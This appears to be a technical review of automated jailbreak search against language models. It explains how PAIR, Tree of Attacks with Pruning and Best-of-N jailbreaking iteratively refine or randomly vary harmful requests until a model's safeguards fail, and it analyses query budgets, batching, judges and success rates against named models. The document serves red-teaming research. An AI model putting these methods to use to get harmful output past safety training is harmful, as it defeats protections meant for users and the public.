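# Sequential and batched search in automated jailbreak discovery

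## How automated jailbreak search works and what batching changes

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its safeguards should have blocked. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like weapons and fraud, and many add filters that screen inputs and outputs. To jailbreak a model, an attacker keeps the forbidden request but changes its presentation, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play, until the model complies. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find and fix such weaknesses.

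Jailbreaks still work on current models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first plainly and then as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark applies only a fixed set of known techniques. In automated red teaming, a program often searches for jailbreaks by trying prompt after prompt against a particular model, and it may use the results to decide what to try next.

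### The loop

Automated jailbreak search repeats four steps. An attacker, which may be a simple program or a second language model, proposes a prompt. The target, which is the model under test, answers. A judge, which may be a classifier, a language model or a person, decides whether the answer fulfils the harmful request. The attacker then refines its prompt based on the result. The harmful request, which researchers call a behavior, stays fixed throughout. Common test sets contain a hundred or more behaviors.

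Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced an early and much-copied version of this loop under the name PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). They stated the problem in one line:

find P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q_T(P)

Here P is the prompt, T is the target model, and q_T(P) is the probability distribution over T's responses to P. The sign ~ means that R is one sample from that distribution. JUDGE returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.

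Because R is a sample, the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, so repeating a prompt is a form of search. The definition also includes the judge, so changing the judge changes the set of solutions, which is one source of the disputes over published success rates.

In PAIR, the attacker is a language model that keeps a record of the conversation. After each failure, the program adds the prompt, the response and the score to that record, and the attacker sees the whole record when it writes its next prompt. The target sees each prompt without this history, so only the attacker can use what earlier attempts revealed. Much of that information is in the text of the response, because a flat refusal and a half-complete answer can both score 0, while the wording may show the attacker how close it came.

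Search effort can be counted in queries and rounds. A query is one prompt and the target's answer to it, and the query budget is the most queries the tester allows per behavior. A round is a set of queries that the attacker sends together, before using any of their results. The batch size B is the number of queries in a round, so fully sequential search has B = 1.

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of behaviors for which the judge recorded a success. An ASR means little without the budget used to reach it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the success rate as a function of the budget λ, dividing the number of trials that succeed within λ steps by the total number of trials. The resulting curve never falls as λ grows. Another common measure, queries per success, is the average number of queries over successful attacks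 only, so it excludes the queries used on behaviors where the attack failed.

### How much each query can know

Search designs differ in how many earlier results each new prompt can use. A fully sequential loop is at one extreme, where the tenth prompt can use all nine earlier results.

A stream is a line of successive refinements with its own history, and several can run in parallel without sharing anything. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR as N streams of at most K steps each, for a maximum of N·K queries. Their default was 30 streams of 3 steps, so the last query in a stream can use only the two earlier results from that stream, although the 30 streams have produced 60 by then.

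A third design sends queries in batches and pools the results. After each round, the program updates a single statistical model of which candidates look promising and uses it to choose the next batch. Each choice can draw on the results of all completed rounds, but not on those of other queries in the same batch. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of search in chemistry, where laboratory machines can process 96 or more compounds at a time.

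Independent sampling is at the far end, where no query uses the result of any other. For example, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled attacks from 67 components, which allow more than 10^8 valid combinations, and tested 1,000 combinations picked at random. They call an attack "static" if its construction never uses the target's responses and "dynamic" if it queries the target repeatedly and adapts. A static attack can still use a language model to rewrite the prompt, as long as that model does not see the target's responses.

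A search can send queries one at a time without using earlier results to choose later prompts. JailBroken, one of the attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, works this way. At every step, it picks one of eight templates at random and applies it to the original request. Stopping at the first success saves queries, but the attacks don't improve during the search because each prompt is generated independently of the earlier ones.

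### Why teams send queries in batches

The most obvious reason to batch is time, because a sequential search has to wait for the target's answer, then for the judge, then for the attacker's next proposal. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) gives timings from a related task, solving competition mathematics problems. Its method works in rounds and distils the lessons of each round before starting the next. On one test set, this took 1,201 seconds, and a baseline that refines its own answers took 1,382 seconds. A majority vote over independent samples, which can all run at once, took 366 seconds.

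Commercial interfaces and GPU servers handle many requests at once, so a loop that waits for each response before sending the next request leaves most of that capacity idle. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a case study on the Dreadnode platform that ran 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours, or one trial every 1.4 seconds. Running the same trials one after another, at ten seconds each, would have taken more than 21 hours.

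The number of behaviors also increases the query count. Trying each of Maple and colleagues' twelve attacks once on all 264 requests and all eight models would take about 25,000 queries, even without any search.

This last reason is weaker when testers have many behaviors to test. A tester with 200 behaviors can send one query for each, wait for the responses, and then send the next 200. This gives the interface 200 requests to process at once, while the search for each behavior remains fully sequential. However, the tester can't apply what one behavior teaches to another within the same round, and most of the capacity goes unused again near the end, when only a few difficult behaviors remain. Testers therefore have to give up sequential search within a behavior only when they need its result quickly or have too few behaviors to keep the interface busy.

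Engineers also use "batch" to mean grouping inputs so that a GPU processes them together. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation an attack uses in floating-point operations, partly because such hardware choices can change elapsed time by orders of magnitude without changing the number of operations. Dividing a search into rounds, by contrast, can change how many queries the search needs.

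### Overshoot

Batching can add queries in two ways. The simpler one is overshoot. When a query succeeds, the tester has already sent the rest of its batch, including queries that a sequential search would not have sent.

The size of this cost is easy to work out if attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p. A sequential search then needs 1/p queries on average. A batch of B queries contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, because (1 − p)^B is the probability that all of them fail. The expected number of rounds is one divided by that, and each round costs B queries, so the expected total is

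B / (1 − (1 − p)^B)

If each query independently succeeds with probability p = 0.05, sequential search takes 20 queries in 20 rounds on average. Searching in batches of 20 takes more queries, about 31, but only about 1.6 rounds.

| Batch size | Rounds (p = 0.05) | Queries (p = 0.05) | Queries (p = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 22 | 202 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 205 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 31 | 210 |
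| 50 | 1.1 | 54 | 226 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 101 | 254 |

As long as B is small compared with 1/p, batching wastes roughly (B − 1)/2 queries, because the first success falls on average near the middle of its batch. This adds little to the total for a hard target, but the waste matters when the target is weak and the batch is large. If neither search ever elicits the behavior, there is no overshoot, because both use all their allotted queries.

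Real values of p cover that whole range. In Timm and colleagues' random search, 63 of the 1,000 combinations worked broadly against Grok 4.5, meaning that they succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the count was 18, and for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it was zero. (An attempt here is a whole attack tried on many requests, not a single query, but the arithmetic is the same.)

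Whether batching is worth the overshoot depends on the setup cost of each round. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this choice in general form and names queries to language models as a leading application. In the classical Pandora's box problem, a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown rewards, stops at any time and keeps the best reward found. In the batched version, the searcher may open several boxes at once, and each batch has a setup cost T in addition to the cost c of each box. If T is zero, opening boxes one at a time is never worse than batching, because a sequential searcher can imitate any batch by opening the same boxes in turn and ignoring the results until the last one is open.

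When T is positive, batches can be cheaper than sequential search. In the example with p = 0.05, sequential search costs 20T + 20c, while batches of 20 cost about 1.6T + 31c. Batches are therefore cheaper when the tester values the wait for a round (T) at more than about 0.6 times the price of a query (c). Queries to language models often cost a fraction of a cent, so many teams would value the wait at more than that.

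Overshoot alone can eliminate almost all the profit from a search. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) gives an example with n identical boxes. Each costs 1 to open and holds a prize of n + 1 with probability 1/n, so the expected profit per box is 1/n. A searcher who stops at the first prize earns about 0.63 in total when n is large. If the searcher must choose the number of boxes in advance, the best choice is to open one, which earns 1/n. For n = 100, that is 0.63 against 0.01, even though opening one box gives no information about the others. The example depends on the very small profit per box and on the searcher having only one batch. Overshoot is less harmful to a red team that values one jailbreak at far more than the queries needed to find it.

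Overshoot has no effect on the success rate at a fixed budget. The probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and nothing in this formula refers to the grouping of the attempts. With p = 0.05 and a budget of 60, the answer is 95% whether the queries go out singly, in three rounds of 20, or all together. If sequential search reaches a higher ASR than batched search on the same budget and with the same attacker, it must be because later queries were better for knowing how earlier ones had turned out.

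### Stale information

Batching also forces the attacker to choose every query in a round before seeing any of that round's results, so the attacker can't use them until the next round.

Dughmi and colleagues identify a case where that disadvantage disappears. They prove that when every box can be reopened for a fresh independent draw, as with repeated sampling from one model, the best policy is to pick one batch and repeat it unchanged until a reward clears a set threshold. The rewards seen so far determine when to stop but not what to try next. However, the theorem assumes that the searcher knows the odds of every box from the start. An attacker seldom knows how likely a given kind of prompt is to work on a given model, and that is most of what an attacker has to learn.

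As a hypothetical example, suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.05, and each failure the attacker has seen raises the success probability of later attempts by one percentage point. Over 20 queries, a fully sequential search succeeds 96% of the time. A single batch of 20 succeeds only 64% of the time, because the attacker sees no results before sending all the queries. Two rounds of ten reach 88%, and four rounds of five reach 93%. Under these assumptions, a search with four rounds instead of 20 keeps nearly all the benefit of feedback.

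Some theory supports that pattern. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proves that a policy working in batches can do about 63% as well as the best fully sequential policy. To choose k actions from n options, it needs a number of rounds that grows only as log n times log k. The proof assumes a form of diminishing returns, in which the expected gain from an action never rises as more results come in. Jailbreak search may well violate this condition, because a near miss can make a related prompt look far more promising than it did before, and attackers like PAIR try to exploit such near misses.

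At the other extreme, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss can grow almost in proportion to the batch size. In their worst case, a large group of targets lies at the end of a branching path, and each result shows which branch to take next. A sequential searcher can follow these results directly to the targets, while a batch searcher has to guess at many branches at once and wastes most of its queries.

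Their experiments show roughly how much is lost in a less contrived setting. The task was to find as many active compounds as possible with 500 queries, in collections of more than 100,000 compounds where fewer than 1.5% were active. The search always uses all 500 queries, so there is no overshoot and any loss comes from stale information. Their strongest method, which plans ahead for the remaining budget, found 295 active compounds one query at a time and about 264 in batches of 100, a drop of 11%. With a greedy method that always tests the most likely candidates, the number found fell from 270 to 208, or 23%.

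How the program fills its batches thus mattered about as much as their size. The planning method found 281 compounds in batches of 50, more than the greedy method found with full feedback after every query. This is partly because the top candidates on a greedy list tend to resemble one another, and a batch of near-duplicates yields little more information than one of them would. In batches of five, the planning method found 301 compounds, slightly more than it found sequentially. Jiang and colleagues suspect that small batches pushed it to explore more. The result is consistent with the proof that sequential search is never worse, because the proof concerns perfect policies and practical ones only approximate them.

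Drug compounds have measured chemical features, and similar compounds tend to behave alike. Whether prompts offer an attacker similar regularity has to be tested, and the results so far are mixed. Ehghaghi and colleagues gave a version of PAIR and the random templates of JailBroken the same budget of ten queries. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of behaviors and the templates on 86%. On the final version of Tulu 3 8B, the templates did better, with 90% to PAIR's 79%. Since the two attacks also write quite different prompts, neither gap isolates the value of feedback. Measuring how much a query gains from the results of earlier queries would require running each attack with and without access to those results.

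## PAIR and Tree of Attacks: short parallel streams and pruned branches

With a fixed query budget, a search can favor breadth by running many short streams of refinement, or depth by running a few long ones. The streams can run in parallel, so the number of rounds depends on their length. Thirty streams of three steps need three rounds, while three streams of 30 steps need 30. PAIR and its best-known successor, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), both favor breadth, and papers on newer attacks often use them as baselines.

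### Why PAIR stops after three steps

Chao and colleagues first published PAIR in October 2023 and revised the paper in July 2024. Within a stream, the attacker writes each new prompt along with a few sentences on how it should improve on the last one. The search ends when any of the N streams succeeds or when every stream has used its K steps. They expected a few long streams to suit tasks that need a lot of refinement, and many short streams to suit a shallow search over many different openings.

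PAIR's developers chose the number of streams (N) and the maximum steps per stream (K) by running streams of up to 12 steps against Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, with Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. Attacks succeeded most often on the first or second query of a stream, and further steps helped less and less. At depths above 50, the success rate fell because the attacker got stuck in a loop. They chose N = 30 and K = 3, for a maximum of 90 queries per behavior.

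The attacker's limited memory may contribute to the loops. In long streams, PAIR keeps only the attacker's most recent turns to fit the model's context window, and an attacker without its early failures in context can easily repeat them. If this does contribute to the loops, the useful depth depends on the attacker, and one with a longer context might keep making progress for more steps than Mixtral did.

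How much refinement helps also depends on the target model. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, with PAIR succeeding on 88% of behaviors, and refinement can add little when a model complies with the first or second prompt. Chao and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on any of the models that resisted PAIR.

A count of successes by depth can also make refinement look less useful than it is. Suppose each query succeeds with probability 40% on half the behaviors and 2% on the other half, and refinement makes no difference. With one stream per behavior, the first query succeeds 21% of the time. The twelfth succeeds only about 2% of the time in the streams that get that far, because nearly all the easy behaviors have dropped out by then. The success rate falls even though the prompts don't get worse. In this case, it would not matter how the tester divided the budget into streams.

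### What the published query counts leave out

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last two also include the queries used on behaviors where PAIR failed, assuming each failure took all 90.

| Target model | ASR | Queries per success | Queries per behavior, with failures | All queries divided by successes |
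|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 20 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 61 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 89 | 2,200 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 88 | 2,900 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | 90 | none |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows a lasting problem with queries per success. The average covers only the behaviors on which an attack succeeded, so the more often the attack fails, the more of its queries the average leaves out. PAIR succeeded on only three of 100 behaviors against Claude Instant, yet its average of 13.7 queries makes that model look easier to break than GPT-4, at 23.7. When the queries from failures are included, PAIR used about 2,900 queries per success against Claude Instant and 121 against GPT-4.

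Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Break Me If You Can*, report the same pattern on newer models. PAIR needed 52.7 calls per success against GPT-5.1, where it succeeded on 49.2% of behaviors, and only 28.4 against Claude Opus 4.5, where it succeeded on 3.7%. These counts include calls to the attacker model. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, average calls over both successes and failures, reasoning that this reflects what a tester would use on a new set of requests.

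The published figures also leave out overshoot. If PAIR sent the opening prompts of all 30 streams at once, every success would take at least 30 queries, but the average on Vicuna is 10.0. The queries must therefore have been counted as if the search stopped at the first success or ran fewer streams at a time. A tester who wants the answer in three rounds should expect to send at least 30 queries for every behavior.

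Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as PAIR's judge because it rarely mistakes a harmless answer for a jailbreak. However, on 100 responses that three experts had labeled, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. PAIR will therefore often keep querying after it has already succeeded, which raises the query count.

### Dividing 90 queries

A hypothetical example shows how breadth and depth trade off. Suppose that the first query in a stream succeeds with probability 3%, the second with 5%, the third with 4% and every later one with 1%, in each case given that the earlier ones failed. The rise at the second step represents what the attacker learns from its first failure, and the drop after the third represents diminishing returns. If p_k is the chance of success at step k and the streams are independent, N streams of depth K succeed with probability

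1 − [(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) ⋯ (1 − p_K)]^N

The expression in square brackets is the chance that one stream fails at every step, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N streams fail.

| Streams × depth | Maximum rounds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90 × 1 | 1 | 93.6% |
| 45 × 2 | 2 | 97.5% |
| 30 × 3 | 3 | 97.5% |
| 18 × 5 | 5 | 92.3% |
| 9 × 10 | 10 | 82.4% |
| 3 × 30 | 30 | 69.3% |
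| 1 × 90 | 90 | 63.1% |

With one query per stream, the attacker never refines anything, and the search fails 6.4% of the time. With three queries per stream, the failure rate drops to 2.5%. With 30, it is much higher, because each query after the third has a 1% chance of success, while the first query of a new stream has a 3% chance.

When the probabilities are small, another step is worth taking as long as its chance of success is higher than the average over the steps before it. Here the average after two steps is 4%, and the third step also has a 4% chance, so 45 streams of two steps and 30 streams of three steps do equally well. The fourth step has a 1% chance, which lowers the average.

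A sequential search doesn't have to use long streams. A tester could also run the 30 short streams one after another, stop at the first success, and reach the same 97.5% with about 24 queries on average, compared with about 45 for rounds of 30. The deep searches in the table do badly because they stay with a stream that has stopped improving, but a sequential searcher can start a new one instead.

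### Streams that repeat one another

The example assumes that the streams are independent. Mehrotra and colleagues found that many of the prompts PAIR generated in its first iteration followed nearly identical strategies. They suspect this happens because the attacker starts every stream from the same conversation. Both teams also ran their target models at temperature 0 where they could. At that setting, a model gives much the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, so a duplicate prompt is almost a wasted query.

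Duplication can reverse the ranking in the table. As an extreme case, suppose the attacker has only three openings, and streams that share an opening are exact copies of each other. Ninety streams of one query then contain only three distinct queries and succeed 9% of the time. Thirty streams of three steps succeed 31% of the time. Three streams of 30 steps still succeed 69% of the time, provided each has its own opening.

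Real streams lie in between, because the attacker samples its prompts at random. With the probabilities above, 30 × 3 beats 3 × 30 if at least ten of the 30 streams are effectively distinct. For 90 × 1 to beat it, at least 39 of the 90 streams have to be effectively distinct.

Streams are also correlated because they all attack the same behavior. Suppose half the behaviors can never be elicited and the other half are twice as vulnerable at every step as in the example. Then 90 × 1 and 30 × 3 both succeed on about 50% of behaviors, and 3 × 30 succeeds on 45%. The advantage of breadth shrinks from 28 points to about five, because extra streams add little on behaviors that no search can elicit or that almost any search would.

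A tester can reduce duplication by giving the streams different starting instructions. The revised version of PAIR divides its streams among three sets of instructions, each built around a different style of persuasion. This can't have added much against Vicuna, since one of the three sets found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks when Chao and colleagues tested it alone. The gain may be larger on other targets. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of PAIR with one stream of three steps. Several starting templates together covered 19 percentage points more of the test prompts than the best single template on Mistral-7B, and 18 points more on Qwen3-0.6B. Part of that gain comes from the extra queries, because each added template requires another run.

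### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

TAP lets a promising line split into several. Its search forms a tree whose root is the original request. Every other node is a prompt, stored with the conversation that led to it. Three numbers limit the size of the tree. The branching factor b is how many refinements the attacker writes from each surviving prompt, the width w is the most prompts that can survive a layer, and the depth d is the maximum number of layers. Each layer has four steps:

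1. The attacker writes b refinements of every surviving prompt.
2. An evaluator, which is another language model, deletes the refinements that no longer ask for the information in the original request.
3. The program sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. If more than w prompts are left, the program keeps the w with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

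TAP prunes twice, at steps 2 and 4. The off-topic check at step 2 happens before the prompts are sent to the target, so it saves target queries but requires calls to the evaluator. The query counts Mehrotra and colleagues report for TAP include only calls to the target.

With a branching factor of b = 1 and no pruning, Tree of Attacks builds a single chain of refinements, which is one PAIR stream.

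Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. The first layer holds at most four prompts, the second at most 16, and each later one at most 40, and the total cannot exceed w·b·d = 400 queries. The program can process a whole layer in parallel, so TAP is a batched search with at most about ten rounds. The small early batches should help limit overshoot, because easy behaviors are jailbroken before the batches grow.

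On 50 harmful requests, TAP did better than PAIR against nearly every target. Against GPT-4 Turbo it succeeded on 84% with an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with 47.1. The comparison somewhat favors TAP because the two attacks had different query limits. PAIR averaged exactly 60 queries on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, which implies that its limit was 60, compared with 400 for TAP. The difference matters most on hard targets. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% and PAIR on 24%, but TAP averaged 116.2 queries to PAIR's 55.0. That is about 194 queries per success for TAP and 229 for PAIR, so most of TAP's higher success rate there came with a proportionate increase in queries. TAP was much more efficient against GPT-4 Turbo, where it used about 27 queries per success to PAIR's 107.

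The size of the gap also depends on who judges the responses. GPT-4 judged them for the figures above, and it also served as the evaluator during the search. When Mehrotra and colleagues labeled the responses themselves, without knowing which attack had produced them, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell to 76% and PAIR's rose to 58%, which cut the difference from 40 points to 18.

To find out which part of TAP does the work, they removed branching and off-topic pruning in turn, again with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

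| Variant | Branching factor | Off-topic pruning | ASR | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 4 | Yes | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without pruning | 4 | No | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 1 | Yes | 48% | 33.1 |

Pruning off-topic prompts more than halved the number of queries. It may also have raised the success rate, although the 12-point difference is only six behaviors out of 50 and could be due to chance. Mehrotra and colleagues give a plausible reason for such an increase. Without the off-topic check, off-topic prompts can fill all ten surviving places in a layer and push out every on-topic prompt.

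The 36-point loss without branching is too large to be chance, but it is hard to interpret. A single chain uses far fewer queries than a tree, so Mehrotra and colleagues repeated it 40 times and counted a success if any repetition worked. This allowed up to 400 queries, but the variant averaged only 33.1. Even if all of those queries had gone to the 52% of behaviors where it failed, each behavior would have received about 64, or fewer than two per repetition. Most chains evidently sent the target very few prompts, probably because the evaluator kept deleting off-topic ones. The experiment therefore compares a tree with many very short chains and does not show how well long, unbroken chains would do.

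### What one branch learns from another

PAIR's streams share only the signal to stop, so a near miss in one of them is no help to the others.

In TAP, a new prompt inherits the conversation of the prompt it refines, including all the earlier attempts, answers and scores on that path. Sibling prompts therefore share a history, but neither is written using the other's result, and two prompts in the same layer may have no attempts in common. Mehrotra and colleagues kept the histories separate so that the branches would explore different strategies. Branches affect each other only through the ranking at the end of each layer, when a low score can eliminate a branch and the next prompts descend from branches that scored better.

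Keeping histories apart also limits the lasting damage a bad history can do. Mehrotra and colleagues found that when an off-topic prompt stayed in the attacker's history, the next prompt was up to 50% more likely to be off-topic too. More feedback doesn't help if the attacker copies its own mistakes. This may also be part of why PAIR gains little from depth, since it has no check that would remove such prompts.

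### The quality of the feedback

In an early test, a more informative judge did not improve TAP's search. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the judge's ten-point scale with a yes or no, and the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo went from 84% to 86% with about the same number of queries. With binary scores, every failed prompt gets the same score, so the choice of which ones to keep after each layer becomes arbitrary. Choosing them by score had apparently contributed little. Many of these searches may have ended before the tree exceeded its width limit, and the attacker could still learn from the full text of each answer.

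Chao and colleagues ran a related test on PAIR in which the attacker no longer had to write an assessment of how to improve. The success rate on Vicuna dropped from 93% to 87%. In their main results, what appears to be the same default setup scored 88%, so the six-point drop may just be variation between runs.

The judge's accuracy matters far more when it also decides when to stop the search. When GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the judge, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge repeatedly misclassified failed attempts as successful, so the search ended after 4.4 queries on average.

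Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built an attack that gives the attacker much more detailed feedback. It runs six streams, divided among four starting strategies. After each answer, a judge model named Jev estimates whether the target engaged with the request and how relevant, specific and complete the answer was. The attacker receives an overall score, a sentence identifying the main weakness, and an instruction either to fix that weakness or to change strategy. A stream that has tried every strategy without success restarts from the best conversation found in any of the six, so a stream here can build on another's results.

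With ten queries per behavior, this attack succeeded on an average of 84.4% of behaviors across five open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP and 58.8% for PAIR. If its six streams take turns, four of them get a second query and none gets a third. The restart from the best conversation can't have contributed, because a stream has to try six strategies first. The gain at this budget must therefore have come from something that works within one refinement.

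Tan and colleagues did not test the attack without the diagnostic feedback, and the methods also differ in other ways. They took the results for PAIR and TAP from the first ten queries of longer runs, with PAIR set to 30 streams. If those streams ran in parallel, PAIR's first ten queries were all opening prompts, so it could not refine any of them. TAP's first layer has at most four prompts, so it could use one round of results within ten queries. The ranking of the three attacks would then fit the idea that even one round of feedback helps, but TAP also prunes, and the third attack begins with deliberately varied strategies.

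The judges differ as well. Each attack used its own judge to pick the prompt it submitted, and a separate classifier then decided whether that prompt had worked. A more accurate judge would raise the measured success rate by picking better from the same ten attempts, even if its feedback did not improve the attacker's prompts. It would also stop the search at better times. When Tan and colleagues raised the score at which their attack stops from 0.5 to 0.8, the success rate rose from 83.2% to 90.6%, and the average number of queries rose from 6.7 to 13.0. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries without improving the success rate.

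### Harder targets and deeper searches

PAIR uses short streams because of results on an easy target, and later work suggests that resistant models take longer to break. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to write out the intention behind a request before answering it. They attacked these models, and others with existing defenses, using PAIR with 15 streams of up to three steps. Most of the existing defenses failed at the first step. The newly trained models took substantially more steps to break and broke less often. PAIR's final success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 19% with the new training and 88% with no added defense.

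The extra steps may have helped because they added queries, not because they refined the prompts. Each step in that experiment adds 15 queries, so a success at the third step comes after 30 failed attempts, and 15 fresh openings might have worked just as well. To separate the two explanations, Yeo and colleagues would have needed to compare 15 streams of three steps with 45 single queries on the same hardened model.

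The budget tests by Tan and colleagues raise the same problem. Going from 10 to 40 queries raised their attack's average success rate on the five open models only from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more resistant model, the rate rose from 19% to 31%. Since the number of streams stayed at six, the extra queries went into deeper steps, up to about the seventh in each stream. Steps well past the three that PAIR allows evidently still produced successes on Claude Haiku 5.5. The experiment doesn't show whether new streams would have produced more.

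*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence for depth, though on a neighboring problem. It describes an attack that plants distracting elements on the screen of an AI agent that operates a computer. Against one such agent, a single attempt succeeded 11.07% of the time, and three parallel attempts 24.18%. After five rounds of refinement, a single line of attempts reached 49.15%, and three parallel lines 50.96%. Independent attempts at 11.07% each would succeed about 30% of the time in three tries and 44% in five. The parallel attempts did worse than this, as one would expect if they resembled one another, while the refined attempts did better. In this setting, an attempt that used earlier results helped more than another made in parallel. However, the attack edits a screen instead of a prompt, and its refinement steps may work better than PAIR's.

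Kulshreshtha and colleagues directly compared breadth-first and depth-first search in an attack that steers the target over several turns of one conversation and explores the possible continuations as a tree. Breadth-first search finishes every node at one depth before going deeper, while depth-first search follows one branch to its end before returning to the others. Over 50 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, breadth-first search needed 7.9 queries on average and depth-first search 10.6. Depth-first search also had more runs with very high query counts, because it sometimes kept following a failing branch.

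The comparison covers one model, and the trees in their standard setup were at most three layers deep, so it applies mainly to short searches. Within that range, success rates on GPT-5.1 still rose steeply with each layer, while Mistral-7B was already easy to break at the first layer.

Breadth-first order also suits batching. Nodes at the same depth don't depend on one another's results, so a program can send all their queries together, while a depth-first search has to wait for each answer before choosing the next node. In this comparison, breadth-first search used fewer queries, and a tester could also run it in fewer rounds.

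## Best-of-N jailbreaking: search without feedback

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends random variations of a request to the target until one succeeds. The variations are independent, so a tester can send all N at once. This is the extreme case of a search that never refines its prompts and so depends entirely on how many different ones it can try.

### The original experiment

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful behaviors. For text, a program made small random changes to the characters of each request, keeping it readable, and sent up to N = 10,000 variations to each target at temperature 1. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the team reviewed every flagged answer by hand. They counted an answer as a jailbreak if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

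At the full budget, the attack succeeded on 89% of behaviors against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024. Sending each plain request once succeeded on 0.6% of behaviors against Claude and none against Gemini. Much of the gain came by N = 100, when the success rate was already 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, 100 queries for each of the 159 requests cost $9 in total.

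A prompt that succeeds once usually fails when the attacker sends it again. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times, and the prompts worked about 20% of the time across text, image and audio attacks, or 30% for text alone. Success therefore depends partly on chance, both in the choice of variation and in the target's random choice of words.

With 500 queries per behavior, varying the request gave success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeating it unchanged on three text models. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the final success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other text models in between.

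### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rises with N in a regular way. For most models, it closely followed

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

The constant a sets the starting level, and b sets how quickly more attempts help. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the share of behaviors still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in N cuts that share by the same factor. This relationship is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The slope b was similar for many models, but a varied widely.

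A power law can be used to forecast the success rate of an attack with many samples from one with fewer. Using the first 1,000 samples, Hughes and colleagues predicted the text results at N = 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Across text, images and audio, the average error was 4.6 points. The forecasts were accurate for models with low final attack success rates but consistently too low for models with high ones, so a developer relying on them would underestimate the risk for the most vulnerable models.

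The curve also shows what batching costs. Here the only cost is overshoot, but with budgets this large it is considerable. A power law through the two published figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, gives about 62% at N = 1,000. The attack on all 159 behaviors would then need roughly these totals:

| Schedule for each behavior | Maximum rounds | Total queries |
|---|---|---|
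| One query at a time | 10,000 | 450,000 |
| Batches of 100, then 900, then 9,000 | 3 | 640,000 |
| One batch of 10,000 | 1 | 1,590,000 |

All three schedules reach 78%. Checking the results twice along the way removes most of the overshoot, because many behaviors drop out after the small first batch.

### Why varied success rates produce a power law

If each attempt at a behavior succeeds with fixed probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and confirmed that each behavior follows an exponential curve. The power law appears only in the average over behaviors, because some are far harder than others.

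Two test sets with the same average p can have very different success rates after repeated attempts. If every behavior has p = 1%, the attack succeeds on about 63% of them (1 − 0.99^100) within 100 attempts. If the attack instead always succeeds on 1% of behaviors and never on the rest, the average p is still 1%, but the success rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

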